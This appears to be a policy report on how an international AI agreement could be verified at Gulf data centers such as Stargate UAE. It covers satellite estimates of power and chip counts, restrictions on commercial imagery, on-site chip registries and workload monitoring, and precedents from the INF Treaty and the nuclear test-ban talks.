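If the UAE and the United States both declared the chips at Stargate UAE, other parties would want to compare the declarations with evidence that neither government supplied. Anyone can get some of this evidence from commercial satellite images of the site, statements by builders and suppliers, and the permits that regulators in some countries publish.

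Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of large AI data centers, has the most detailed public method for estimating computing capacity from such evidence. According to its *Methodology*, the database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent.

### Estimating a site's power from outside

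An analyst first has to find the site. Epoch usually starts from company announcements, news reports or social media posts, then searches satellite images of the area they mention. From above, a large data hall looks much like a warehouse, but analysts can recognize it by the equipment around it, especially the cooling units, the rows of backup generators and the substation that connects it to the grid.

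Images taken over several months show when construction began and how fast it is going. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten meters per pixel, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares such images with press releases from Khazna, the developer of Stargate UAE, about a 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman. In October 2024, Khazna said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by April it had also postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

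The cooling equipment gives the best estimate of size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. On images with 30 centimeters per pixel or better, an analyst can count the cooling units and the fans on each. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas turn the result into power:

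- IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

*IT power* is the electricity the servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead corrects for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies. *PUE*, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better information.

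At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once got 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

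Substations and power lines provide a separate check, since a site can't draw more from the grid than its connection allows. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, one substation looked about as large as another whose capacity the local utility had given as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred a similar capacity for it, which agrees with what the utility said xAI would receive. It could do this only because the utility had published a figure for the other substation.

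Some sites also generate their own power with gas turbines, whose cylindrical exhaust stacks are easy to count from above. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus by April 2025, although xAI had permission for only 15. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints, so outside observers in effect enforced a numerical limit on equipment.

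None of these features shows whether a data center is running, because a chiller looks the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off. Epoch sometimes uses thermal video from drones to establish when a site has started up, but an outsider could hardly fly a drone over a campus near an Emirati air base. Thermal satellites may become an alternative. SatVu launched one, HotSat-2, in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that this would show useful heat signatures from buildings and chillers, but treats the method as a subject for future research.

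The last step is to compare the images with documents. American air quality permits usually list a site's backup generators and their capacity, which often matches the site's peak demand. Tenders can reveal a project before construction begins, as with Humain's planned 100 MW facility in Riyadh. Companies also disclose some figures. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch collected six estimates of total power from different sources. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

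### From power to chips

Nvidia sells the GB300 in a system of 72 chips that draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per chip. Dividing a site's computing load by 1.94 kilowatts gives the number of chips, about 100,000 for 200 megawatts and 500,000 for 1 gigawatt.

This assumes that all of the stated power goes to the AI systems, and developers often don't make clear what their megawatts include. Epoch adds 14 percent to the power of the AI servers for other IT equipment. If the figure covers the whole site, the analyst also has to divide by the PUE, here taken as 1.4. The same "200 MW" can then mean quite different numbers of chips:

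| What the 200 MW covers | GB300 chips |
|---|---|
| AI systems only | 103,000 |
| All IT equipment | 90,000 |
| The whole site, including cooling | 64,000 |

The parties to an agreement could remove this ambiguity by defining the term, but the measurement error would remain. For a 1 GW computing load, a 10 percent error is enough to miss about 50,000 chips, half as many as Stargate UAE's first phase is expected to hold.

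A 10 percent margin of error would be much narrower than the one Epoch AI claims. It estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it put a site at 1 GW, the true figure would probably be between about 710 MW and 1.4 GW, or 360,000 to 700,000 chips. In comparisons with other evidence, the cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it is likely to be less accurate on a new site.

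Satellite images could therefore expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of two. If the UAE declared 250,000 chips at a campus with enough cooling for 500,000, other parties would have good reason to ask for an explanation. A declaration of 450,000 would be too close to the estimate to question. Analysts can measure growth more precisely, at least where a developer repeats the same design. Once inspectors had counted the chips in one building, analysts could count its copies from above, and the only uncertainty would be whether their contents differed.

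### What Epoch's database contains on Stargate UAE

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, covers the largest Gulf site and gives its current capacity as zero. It includes one high-resolution image, from November 16, 2025, when the first two buildings were partly complete. Land clearing had begun in June 2025.

The page also lists both buildings as operational on December 1, 2026, with 200 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100-equivalents. This is a projection, but a reader could easily mistake it for an observation. Epoch judged that in November 2025 the buildings were three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. Khazna expected to finish Ajman in December 2026, so Epoch concluded that Stargate UAE could be ready at about the same time. The date depends on a year-old picture and on the timetable of another project that was already more than a year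 late.

The power figure isn't an independent check either. Epoch's 200 MW matches the figure the companies announced, and Epoch can't have counted chillers, because it lists the type of cooling as unknown. Epoch expects the full gigawatt in January 2028 and projects about 2 million H100-equivalents at that point. That is eight times the first phase's computing capacity for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would hold newer chips.

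### What changes in the desert

The Gulf is in some ways easy to watch. Clouds seldom block the view for long, and little vegetation hides roads, trenches or excavated soil, although dust can blur images. The heat also makes data centers more conspicuous because they need more cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that a Texas site with 1.4 GW of IT power would need about 2 GW in total, partly because of the hot summers. At the same ratio, an Abu Dhabi campus with 1 GW of IT power would need over 400 MW for cooling and other overhead.

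The same heat makes the cooling model less reliable. Air-cooled chillers remove less heat when the air outside is hot, so an analyst who used ratings from a milder climate would overestimate the computing inside. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may be indoors to control their temperature, which hides the transformers that an analyst would otherwise measure.

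Public records are a bigger problem. In Memphis, the public could compare the turbines with a permit, and the utility had published a map of its substations. Gulf governments publish far fewer permits. Their main utilities are also state-owned, so the host government controls the electricity meter readings, which are the best single measure of a campus's size. The UAE could easily share those readings if it joined an agreement, but other parties would have to decide whether to believe them, and could use the satellite estimate to detect only large errors.

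### What images leave open

Commercial satellite images can show that a large data center exists, roughly how big it is and how fast it is growing, but they can't identify its chips. Epoch AI normally infers the type from data on which companies bought which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service three months after its sale. The type of chip greatly affects the estimate of a site's computing power. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese data center with 170 MW of IT power and Huawei's own chips has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's projection for the first phase of Stargate UAE is 2.7 times as high per megawatt, though an analyst who saw only the chillers would have rated the two sites as nearly equal.

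Cooling equipment shows how many chips a hall could support, but the owner may have installed fewer. Images don't show legal ownership or customers. Epoch lists G42 only as the "likely" owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, and warns that the deals AI companies make to rent computing are often secret. Images also don't show whether the chips are training a model or running one. Finding that out would require access to the building or its records.

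Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine from them the number and type of chips or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images can't show chips but argues that they can still be used to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity. Both positions are reasonable, and how useful the images are depends on the agreement. A rough outside check on each declared site would help verify an inventory but would add very little to the verification of a training cap.

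### The missile plant at al-Watah

Data centers that their developers advertise are easy to find, so Saudi Arabia's missile program is a better test of whether outsiders can find something that a Gulf state prefers to keep quiet. In 2013, Jane's Defence Weekly published satellite images of a missile base at al-Watah, west of Riyadh. According to NDTV's *Can Saudi Arabia Produce Ballistic Missiles*, the researchers Jeffrey Lewis, David Schmerler and Fabian Hinz later saw in newer images from the American company Planet Labs that the base had gained what appeared to be a missile factory. The Washington Post reported the discovery in January 2019.

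The researchers were right about the building, and the US intelligence community publicly confirmed the expansion later that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia Said to Produce Ballistic Missiles*. But the researchers could not say when the expansion had begun. Forecast International's *Saudi Arabia Reportedly Constructed Missile Production Facility* (2019) gives a range from 2013 to November 2018, the date of the images. Even a two-year delay in detection would be too long for an AI agreement, because a developer can build a large data center on empty land and start operating it in less time. Detection would probably be faster now, because Planet photographs most of the world's land daily.

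It took almost three more years to learn whether the plant was working. This was still unclear in early 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia Seen to Build Missile Factory*. Lewis and Schmerler (2021), in *Saudi Arabia Producing Ballistic Missiles*, concluded from new Planet images that the facility was producing solid-fuel missiles. The main clue was a pit for burning leftover propellant. Waste heat could similarly show whether a data center is operating.

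The case is weaker evidence that analysts could find a site in an unexpected place. The researchers were studying a known missile base, and a rocket-engine test stand has few innocent uses. A medium-sized data center in an industrial district would be easier to hide because it has many innocent uses and analysts would not already be watching the site. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centers without knowing where to look.

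### Dispersed and underground sites

It will be harder to know where to look in the UAE if officials spread the rest of the campus over many sites, which four unnamed sources told Reuters in September 2026 was now likely. In March, Iranian attacks had damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the location of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

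The sources expected the first phase to continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were also considering building some data centers underground and using sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review for security and resilience. The two accounts are compatible if the redesign concerns only later phases. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan. Dispersal is likely but not settled, and building underground or inside mountains is only an option.

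Splitting up the campus would affect each verification signal differently. The table assumes that 4 GW of the campus is split into 40 sites of 100 MW each.

| Signal | 40 smaller sites above ground | Underground sites |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and dates | Easier to confuse with warehouses and factories | Tunnel entrances and excavated rock are visible during construction, but little afterward |
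| Cooling equipment | Visible once analysts have found the site | Heat must still reach the surface, perhaps some distance away |
| Substations and lines | Smaller connections that resemble those of other industry | Lines may still lead to the site, but transformers can be underground |
| On-site generation | Fewer generators in each place | Exhausts and air intakes remain |
| Thermal images | A weaker source at each site | Warm roofs disappear, but vents and chillers remain |
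| Public documents | More contracts, so more chances of a mention | Probably secret for military sites |

Dispersal would make missed sites a bigger problem than errors in the estimates for each site. If Epoch's errors at the 40 sites were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the estimate of the total would usually be within about 5 percent. But if the sites were copies of the same Khazna building, any mistake about its cooling would affect all 40 estimates, so the improvement would be smaller. Analysts would also have to find every site, and missing one would leave about 50,000 chips uncounted. Epoch concedes that it may overlook data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing.

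Small sites could also hide their cooling. In Emirati cities, central plants commonly chill water for many buildings, and an analyst looking at a plant could not tell which of its customers was a data center. On the coast, an operator could cool with seawater, which would produce a plume of warm water but require no rows of fans. These methods would work much better for a 20 MW site than for a 200 MW one.

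Heat limits how much burying a data center can conceal. A 100 MW data center releases 100 MW of heat around the clock, even inside a mountain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names massive chillers as a key reason large data centers are hard to hide. Analysts have even found underground missile bases, which don't have to release this much heat. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia may be expanding ballistic missile force, satellite images show* describes a report by Hinz on an apparent underground base in central Saudi Arabia. Construction began in 2019 and was mostly complete by early 2024, before Hinz published his findings.

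Burial would make the estimate far less accurate. Analysts could no longer measure the halls or compare them with similar buildings, and the cooling equipment would be a less reliable indicator because backup cooling is a likely protective measure. If a site had twice the chillers it needed, counting them would double the estimate.

An agreement would also have to distinguish protection from concealment. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means. Under a similar clause, the UAE could make a good case that it had put a data center inside a mountain to protect it, because Iran had attacked others nearby. The parties could allow underground sites if the host declared them before digging and accepted more inspections there.

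### Who can get the images?

All of these methods require recent pictures, and during the 2026 war with Iran recent pictures of the Gulf became hard to buy. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Planet tightened its rules:

- On March 6 Planet began to hold back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days.
- On March 11 it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.
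- On April 4 it stopped releasing new images of the area indefinitely, with exceptions case by case, and applied the hold to pictures taken since about March 9.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Planet did not at first say whether the US government had asked for the delay. In April, Planet told customers that the government had asked all providers for a voluntary hold. Vantor, another large American provider, also limited access but said that it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request.

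A license condition known as *shutter control* lets the US government order American satellite companies to withhold images. The government has never formally used this power and did not need to in 2026. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with open satellite data, explains in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that the companies are very sensitive to pressure because the US government is their main customer.

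In July Planet released about 250,000 of the withheld images, which covered nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. Limits remained for most of the Middle East (LB.ua, *BBC*, 2026), but it is unclear which applied to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Planet did release at least one September image of a Saudi airport, which appears in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). The same article cites a New York Times report of new American pressure on the companies in November. The official concern is that Iran could use the images to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). According to ABNA24's *Trump administration accused of limiting satellite imagery to conceal wartime damage*,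 a hostile Iranian account of the New York Times report, the restricted area includes large parts of the Persian Gulf.

A two-week delay would hardly matter for monitoring construction, but an indefinite hold would, because Stargate UAE's first two buildings went from bare land to partly built in about five months. The hold may help explain why Epoch's only high-resolution image is a year old, but it can't be the whole reason, because it began almost four months after that image was taken.

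Free European images are a partial substitute. They would show a new building on the campus but not the fans on its chillers. The United States can also influence their release. Al Jazeera's *بطلب أمريكي.. قرار أوروبي بتأخير بث صور أقمار صناعية لمنطقة الخليج* reports that the European Union agreed, at Washington's request, to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of an area in the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours, including the shipping lanes to the Strait of Hormuz.

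The United States and China have their own reconnaissance satellites, so limits on commercial images would not stop either from watching the other's sites in the Gulf. States without such satellites would have to buy images from companies that Washington can influence, even though American firms are to operate Stargate UAE, or from Chinese companies. The United States sanctioned three of those Chinese companies in May for supplying images to Iran. Even without a ban, these states might have to wait for images. The Mint column *Why the Global South needs its own shared space architecture* argues that providers gave most of their capacity to the American military during the fighting in March.

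Buyers can check images from a source they don't trust against images from other sources. When Iran published satellite pictures of damage to American bases, Washington Post reporters compared them with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and found no sign that Iran had faked them. The secretariat of an AI agreement could compare American, European and Chinese pictures of each declared data center in the same way, much as the IAEA's own imagery analysts support its inspections. It would need to buy images regularly and keep them so that it had older pictures for comparison.

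The parties could also promise not to ask companies to withhold images of declared sites. The United States would probably insist on an exception for wartime, and the UAE might want one too, because Stargate UAE is near an air base that Iran has attacked. With such an exception, the promise would have done little to keep images available in the spring of 2026, when builders were still working on the first phase.

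## What must be checked inside a Gulf data center, and who must let inspectors in?

Most agreements would need inspectors inside the building to check what satellite images can't show. Suppose the first phase of Stargate UAE is running, and the UAE has declared 100,000 GB300 chips there and says they only run finished models. An inspection team would first count the chips, which requires access and time but no new technology. It would then check that none had been used in a prohibited training run, but most methods for doing that are still in development.

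### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech procedure in which each operator registers its chips and their location, and inspectors visit to look for a random sample of the registered chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such a registry as high and think it would take less than a year to set up.

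Sampling works well for large discrepancies. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors look for *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly:

- Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips were missing, checking a sample of 300 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting it. At 72 chips to a rack, the site would have about 1,400 racks, and inspectors would have to visit about 270 of them to check the sample. At five minutes a rack, one team would need about 22 hours. Small discrepancies are much harder to find. The draft agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents is between six and seven GB300 chips. For a 95 percent chance of noticing that seven chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 35,000.

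Sampling chips from the registry can't reveal chips that the operator never listed. Inspectors would therefore pick some racks on the floor, check that their chips are in the registry, and open rooms that should be empty.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that each chip is the one on the list. Someone could copy a printed label, and the operator controls the software through which a server reports serial numbers. A better test is to send the chip a random number and have it sign the number with a secret key stored inside it. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device pass the test in the chip's place.

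Cameras, perimeter controls and tamper-evident seals would show whether chips had left the building between visits. Seals don't prevent tampering, and they are awkward in a working data center because technicians regularly open racks to replace failed parts. Each opening would need a registry entry for the chip removed and the one installed. Broken chips would need tracking until they were destroyed, since someone could otherwise easily remove working chips by claiming they were being sent for repair.

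Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, though the chips still go through packaging and server assembly before shipping. The main difficulty is that millions of chips are already in use and no central authority has ever tracked them. This problem is smaller in the Gulf because most of the planned chips haven't arrived yet. The parties could enter a chip bound for Abu Dhabi in the registry before it left Taiwan and check it again on arrival, perhaps with help from any location checks that export licenses require.

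### Checking what the chips compute

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, electrical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

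The table compares the main methods that inspectors could use on site.

| Method | What a clean result shows | Maturity | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals and cameras | The declared chips are present | Usable now, given access | Building layout and hardware |
| Recording external network traffic | No unrecorded data left through the network | Design only | Customers' data, in the samples that inspectors check |
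| Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips | The groups couldn't efficiently train a model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Very little |
| Electrical sensors | The chips' activity resembles the declared work | Tested on single chips | When and how heavily customers use the chips |
| Re-running samples | The declared work produced the declared results | Needs a trusted cluster and better tests for faked data | Models, data and code |
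| Secure environments on chips | The chip ran approved code | Exists, but not secure enough | Little, unless someone breaks the protection |
| Interviews | Staff accounts are consistent | Usable now, with uncertain results | Whatever the staff know |

**Network monitoring.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Splitters on the optical fibers send a copy of the signal to a device that computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all. An auditor can later pick any stretch of traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the hashes match, the operator has not altered the data. A gateway also removes information that could be hidden in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate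 that a demonstration device would cost about as much to build as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

They are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving through the wires. A secretly trained model could still stay in the building, or someone could carry it out on a disk, so guards would have to search people at the door. Baker and colleagues also consider taps between the chips, which could detect the training as it happened. Nobody has yet worked out how to use data from these taps to prove that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

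A simpler option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of users' questions and answers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during joint training. However, this method wouldn't enforce a very low cap. On the same assumptions about speed as before, one group of 128 GB300 chips would take about 36 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, compared with ten years for a cap of 10^26.

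**Electrical sensors.** The current a chip draws varies with the work it does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only (inference and idling) and used it to flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

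These results are promising, but they come from one chip running a small model, and the simulated operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. At the same rate of false alarms, inspectors with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one false alarm, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce 11 an hour. Monitoring whole racks would require only about 1,400 sensors, but Kimpson did not test that.

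The method also depends on a calibration recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the permitted windows used for calibration exceeded it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that set raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training. An operator could conceal that kind of training by running a minute and a half of training during a recording of about half an hour. A test with undisguised training would not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged nearly all of it. At a Gulf site, inspectors would do best to make these recordings themselves before each hall opened to customers.

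Other researchers have instead trained classifiers on labeled examples of both training and inference. Kimpson cites two such studies from 2026, with accuracies of 97 and 98 percent. Detection fell as low as 43 percent for some disguises the classifiers hadn't seen, but in one of the studies a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

**Records and re-running.** An operator can keep a log of every job and let inspectors repeat parts of it. For a permitted training run, this would work as follows:

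1. The operator regularly saves the state of the model during training and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved state.
2. The inspectors choose a stretch between two saved states.
3. The operator supplies both states, the data and the code, and the inspectors check the states against the hashes.
4. A cluster that both sides trust repeats the calculation, and the inspectors compare its result with the second state.

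The comparison has to allow for small differences, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. Replaying saved states takes little computation, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that it gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data that an operator has designed to pass the check.

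The trusted cluster would have access to the most valuable secrets in the building. It would make sense to put it on the campus, under the parties' joint control, so that models and customers' data never had to leave the site. This would also fit the UAE's generally strict rules on where domestic companies may keep their data.

Re-running shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, inspectors would add up the computing in the log and compare it with what the site could have performed. The first phase of Stargate UAE could perform about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would be only 0.15 percent of the total. No log is likely to account for a site's computing that precisely, given failed jobs, idle time and varying chip speeds. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be 15 percent of the total and much harder to hide.

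Baker and colleagues analyze only uses of thousands of chips for multiple months. For example, 5,000 GB300 chips would perform about 10^26 FLOP in three months. Their methods are therefore designed for activity roughly 100 times larger than the cap in the draft agreement. Enforcing a cap that low at a site as large as Stargate UAE would require monitoring that nobody has yet demonstrated.

**Secure environments on chips.** Some chips can run code in a protected area that even their owner can't read or change, and can certify which code they ran. This could give inspectors the most detailed evidence with the least exposure of customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the version on Nvidia's H100 the most relevant today, but concludes that using it for AI governance still requires research and development. Attackers may be able to extract secrets by measuring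 a chip's power use or timing. The method also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which may be a problem for China.

Baker and colleagues regard **interviews and whistleblower programs** as relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In the UAE, most private-sector employees are foreigners whose right to live there usually depends on their job. A technician who reported a hidden training run could lose both the job and the right to stay. A credible whistleblower program would need to offer relocation, and inspectors would need a right to interview former staff abroad.

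### Who has to agree?

At least four parties could block an inspection of a US-operated site in the Gulf.

**The host state** controls visas, customs and the roads to the site. Without its consent, foreign inspectors couldn't lawfully enter the country or bring in their instruments.

**The operator** controls the machines and the logs. A separate landlord may control the building, as Khazna would at Stargate UAE. Who will operate that site is also less certain than the 2025 announcement suggested. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal story from about September 2026 carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease. An agreement should therefore require whoever operates the site to admit inspectors, rather than assign that duty to named companies.

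**The operator's home state** may control the technology. Under American export rules, an inspection that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even if the inspector takes nothing away. Reading a serial number is unlikely to count, but examining a chip's internal software might. The US Commerce Department would need to authorize the agreed procedures in advance, or the operator could cite American law to refuse an inspection.

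**Tenants** control their own models and data, and some tenants may be Emirati government agencies or the armed forces. If another government rented a hall as a data embassy, inspectors might need that government's consent too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution, *managed access*, for sensitive tenants. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. This would work for a chip count, because inspectors can read serial numbers while the computers are logged off, but not for workload verification, because inspectors need to check what the computers are doing.

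The parties might let the UAE exclude a small military hall from workload checks and admit inspectors only to count its chips. The exemption would have to be very small, because even a 20 MW hall could hold about 10,000 GB300 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. A better rule would limit the exempt hall to older chips, or to small groups of chips with slow links between the groups.

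It would be much easier to get all of these consents before the chips arrived than during a dispute. The UAE could consent by treaty, the United States could issue a standing export authorization, and the operator could write inspection rights into every rental contract. Tenants who refused would have to use chips outside the declared site, and the agreement would have to cover those chips too.

### The 1987 agreement with the basing countries

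The United States has solved a similar problem before. In December 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union. The treaty required both countries to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. But many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, and the United States couldn't give Soviet inspectors permission to enter Britain or West Germany.

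Three days after the treaty, the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, the *basing countries* for its missiles. It allowed Soviet inspections on their territory for 13 years (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, 1991). The Soviet Union needed similar consent from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it had its own missiles.

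The basing countries did not become parties to the INF Treaty. They accepted only the duties in the separate agreement, and the United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for the American sites. A Gulf state could use the same arrangement to admit inspectors without joining the main AI agreement. Several of the detailed clauses would also carry over:

| 1987 clause | Use at a US-operated data center in the UAE |
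|---|---|
| Basing countries agreed in advance to the inspections that the treaty provided for | The UAE would not decide on each visit separately |
| They had 15 days to object to a proposed inspector, and only because of a criminal offense or an earlier expulsion | The UAE could not reject inspectors for their nationality |
| They issued visas within 25 days, valid for at least two years | Inspectors could come at short notice |
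| They could examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans and impound anything unrelated to the inspection | The UAE and the operator could check sensors for hidden functions |
| They could nominate one or more of the escorts | An Emirati official could accompany the team |
| The United States could not accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected them without their agreement | The UAE would have a veto over new inspection rights at its sites |

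A basing country had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight after the Americans told it that the Soviet side had filed a flight plan. It might learn which site the inspectors had chosen only an hour before they left the airport, and it had to help them reach the site within nine hours of their naming it. The inspection could last 24 hours, with an extension of up to eight hours. By the estimate above, that would be just enough time for one team to check a sample of 300 chips.

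Inspectors also had diplomatic immunity for their official work, and their papers could not be searched or seized. This could be a problem at a data center, where an inspector's notes or storage device might hold a company's most valuable secrets. An AI agreement could keep the personal immunity but require inspectors to use only computers that stay on site.

Missiles were in several ways easier to inspect than chips. The Los Angeles Times article *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that Soviet inspectors were to count 429 American missiles in Europe. Stargate UAE's first phase would have more than 200 times as many chips, and a person can't tell a permitted chip from a prohibited one by looking at it. After the INF Treaty's three-year deadline for elimination, finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation. An AI agreement would allow the chips to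 stay and restrict their use, so finding a chip would not prove a violation.

The missiles also belonged to one government, which could order its soldiers to open the gates. The chips at Stargate UAE will probably belong to companies, and hundreds of customers may use them. The US government could promise access only if it had the legal power to make the operator comply. Where a Gulf company owns and operates the site, as DataVolt plans to at Oxagon, the United States would have no facility of its own to open, so Saudi Arabia would have to accept the duties directly.

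Speed is an even bigger difference. An operator can replace a training job with an inference job in minutes, whereas nobody could turn a cruise missile into something harmless while the inspectors were on the road. The first phase of Stargate UAE could also complete several runs of 10^24 FLOP within the nine hours. The 1987 timetable would still suit a chip count, since nobody could easily remove thousands of chips in nine hours without being seen on camera. But to verify workloads, inspectors would need sensors and hashed logs that had been recording since long before they arrived, and would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with them.

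### How many inspections?

In the early 1960s, a dispute over how many inspections to allow helped prevent the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from agreeing to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspections were unnecessary and feared they would be a cover for spying.

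The two sides even disagreed about what the United States had already offered. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed two to four inspections a year. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, down from an earlier American demand for 12 to 20. By April 1963 the gap had narrowed, with the Americans asking for seven and the Soviets offering three, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reproduced in the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

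The letter describes a second disagreement, about the order of the talks. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would then be easy. Kennedy and Macmillan thought they couldn't settle on a number until they knew how inspections would work. They had a point, because seven visits with free movement around a site might reveal more than 20 visits confined to a conference room. They also suggested a quota covering several years. A press report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, said the West was believed to have offered 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. No agreement on inspections followed. The treaty that the three countries signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground, where verifying a ban would have required inspections.

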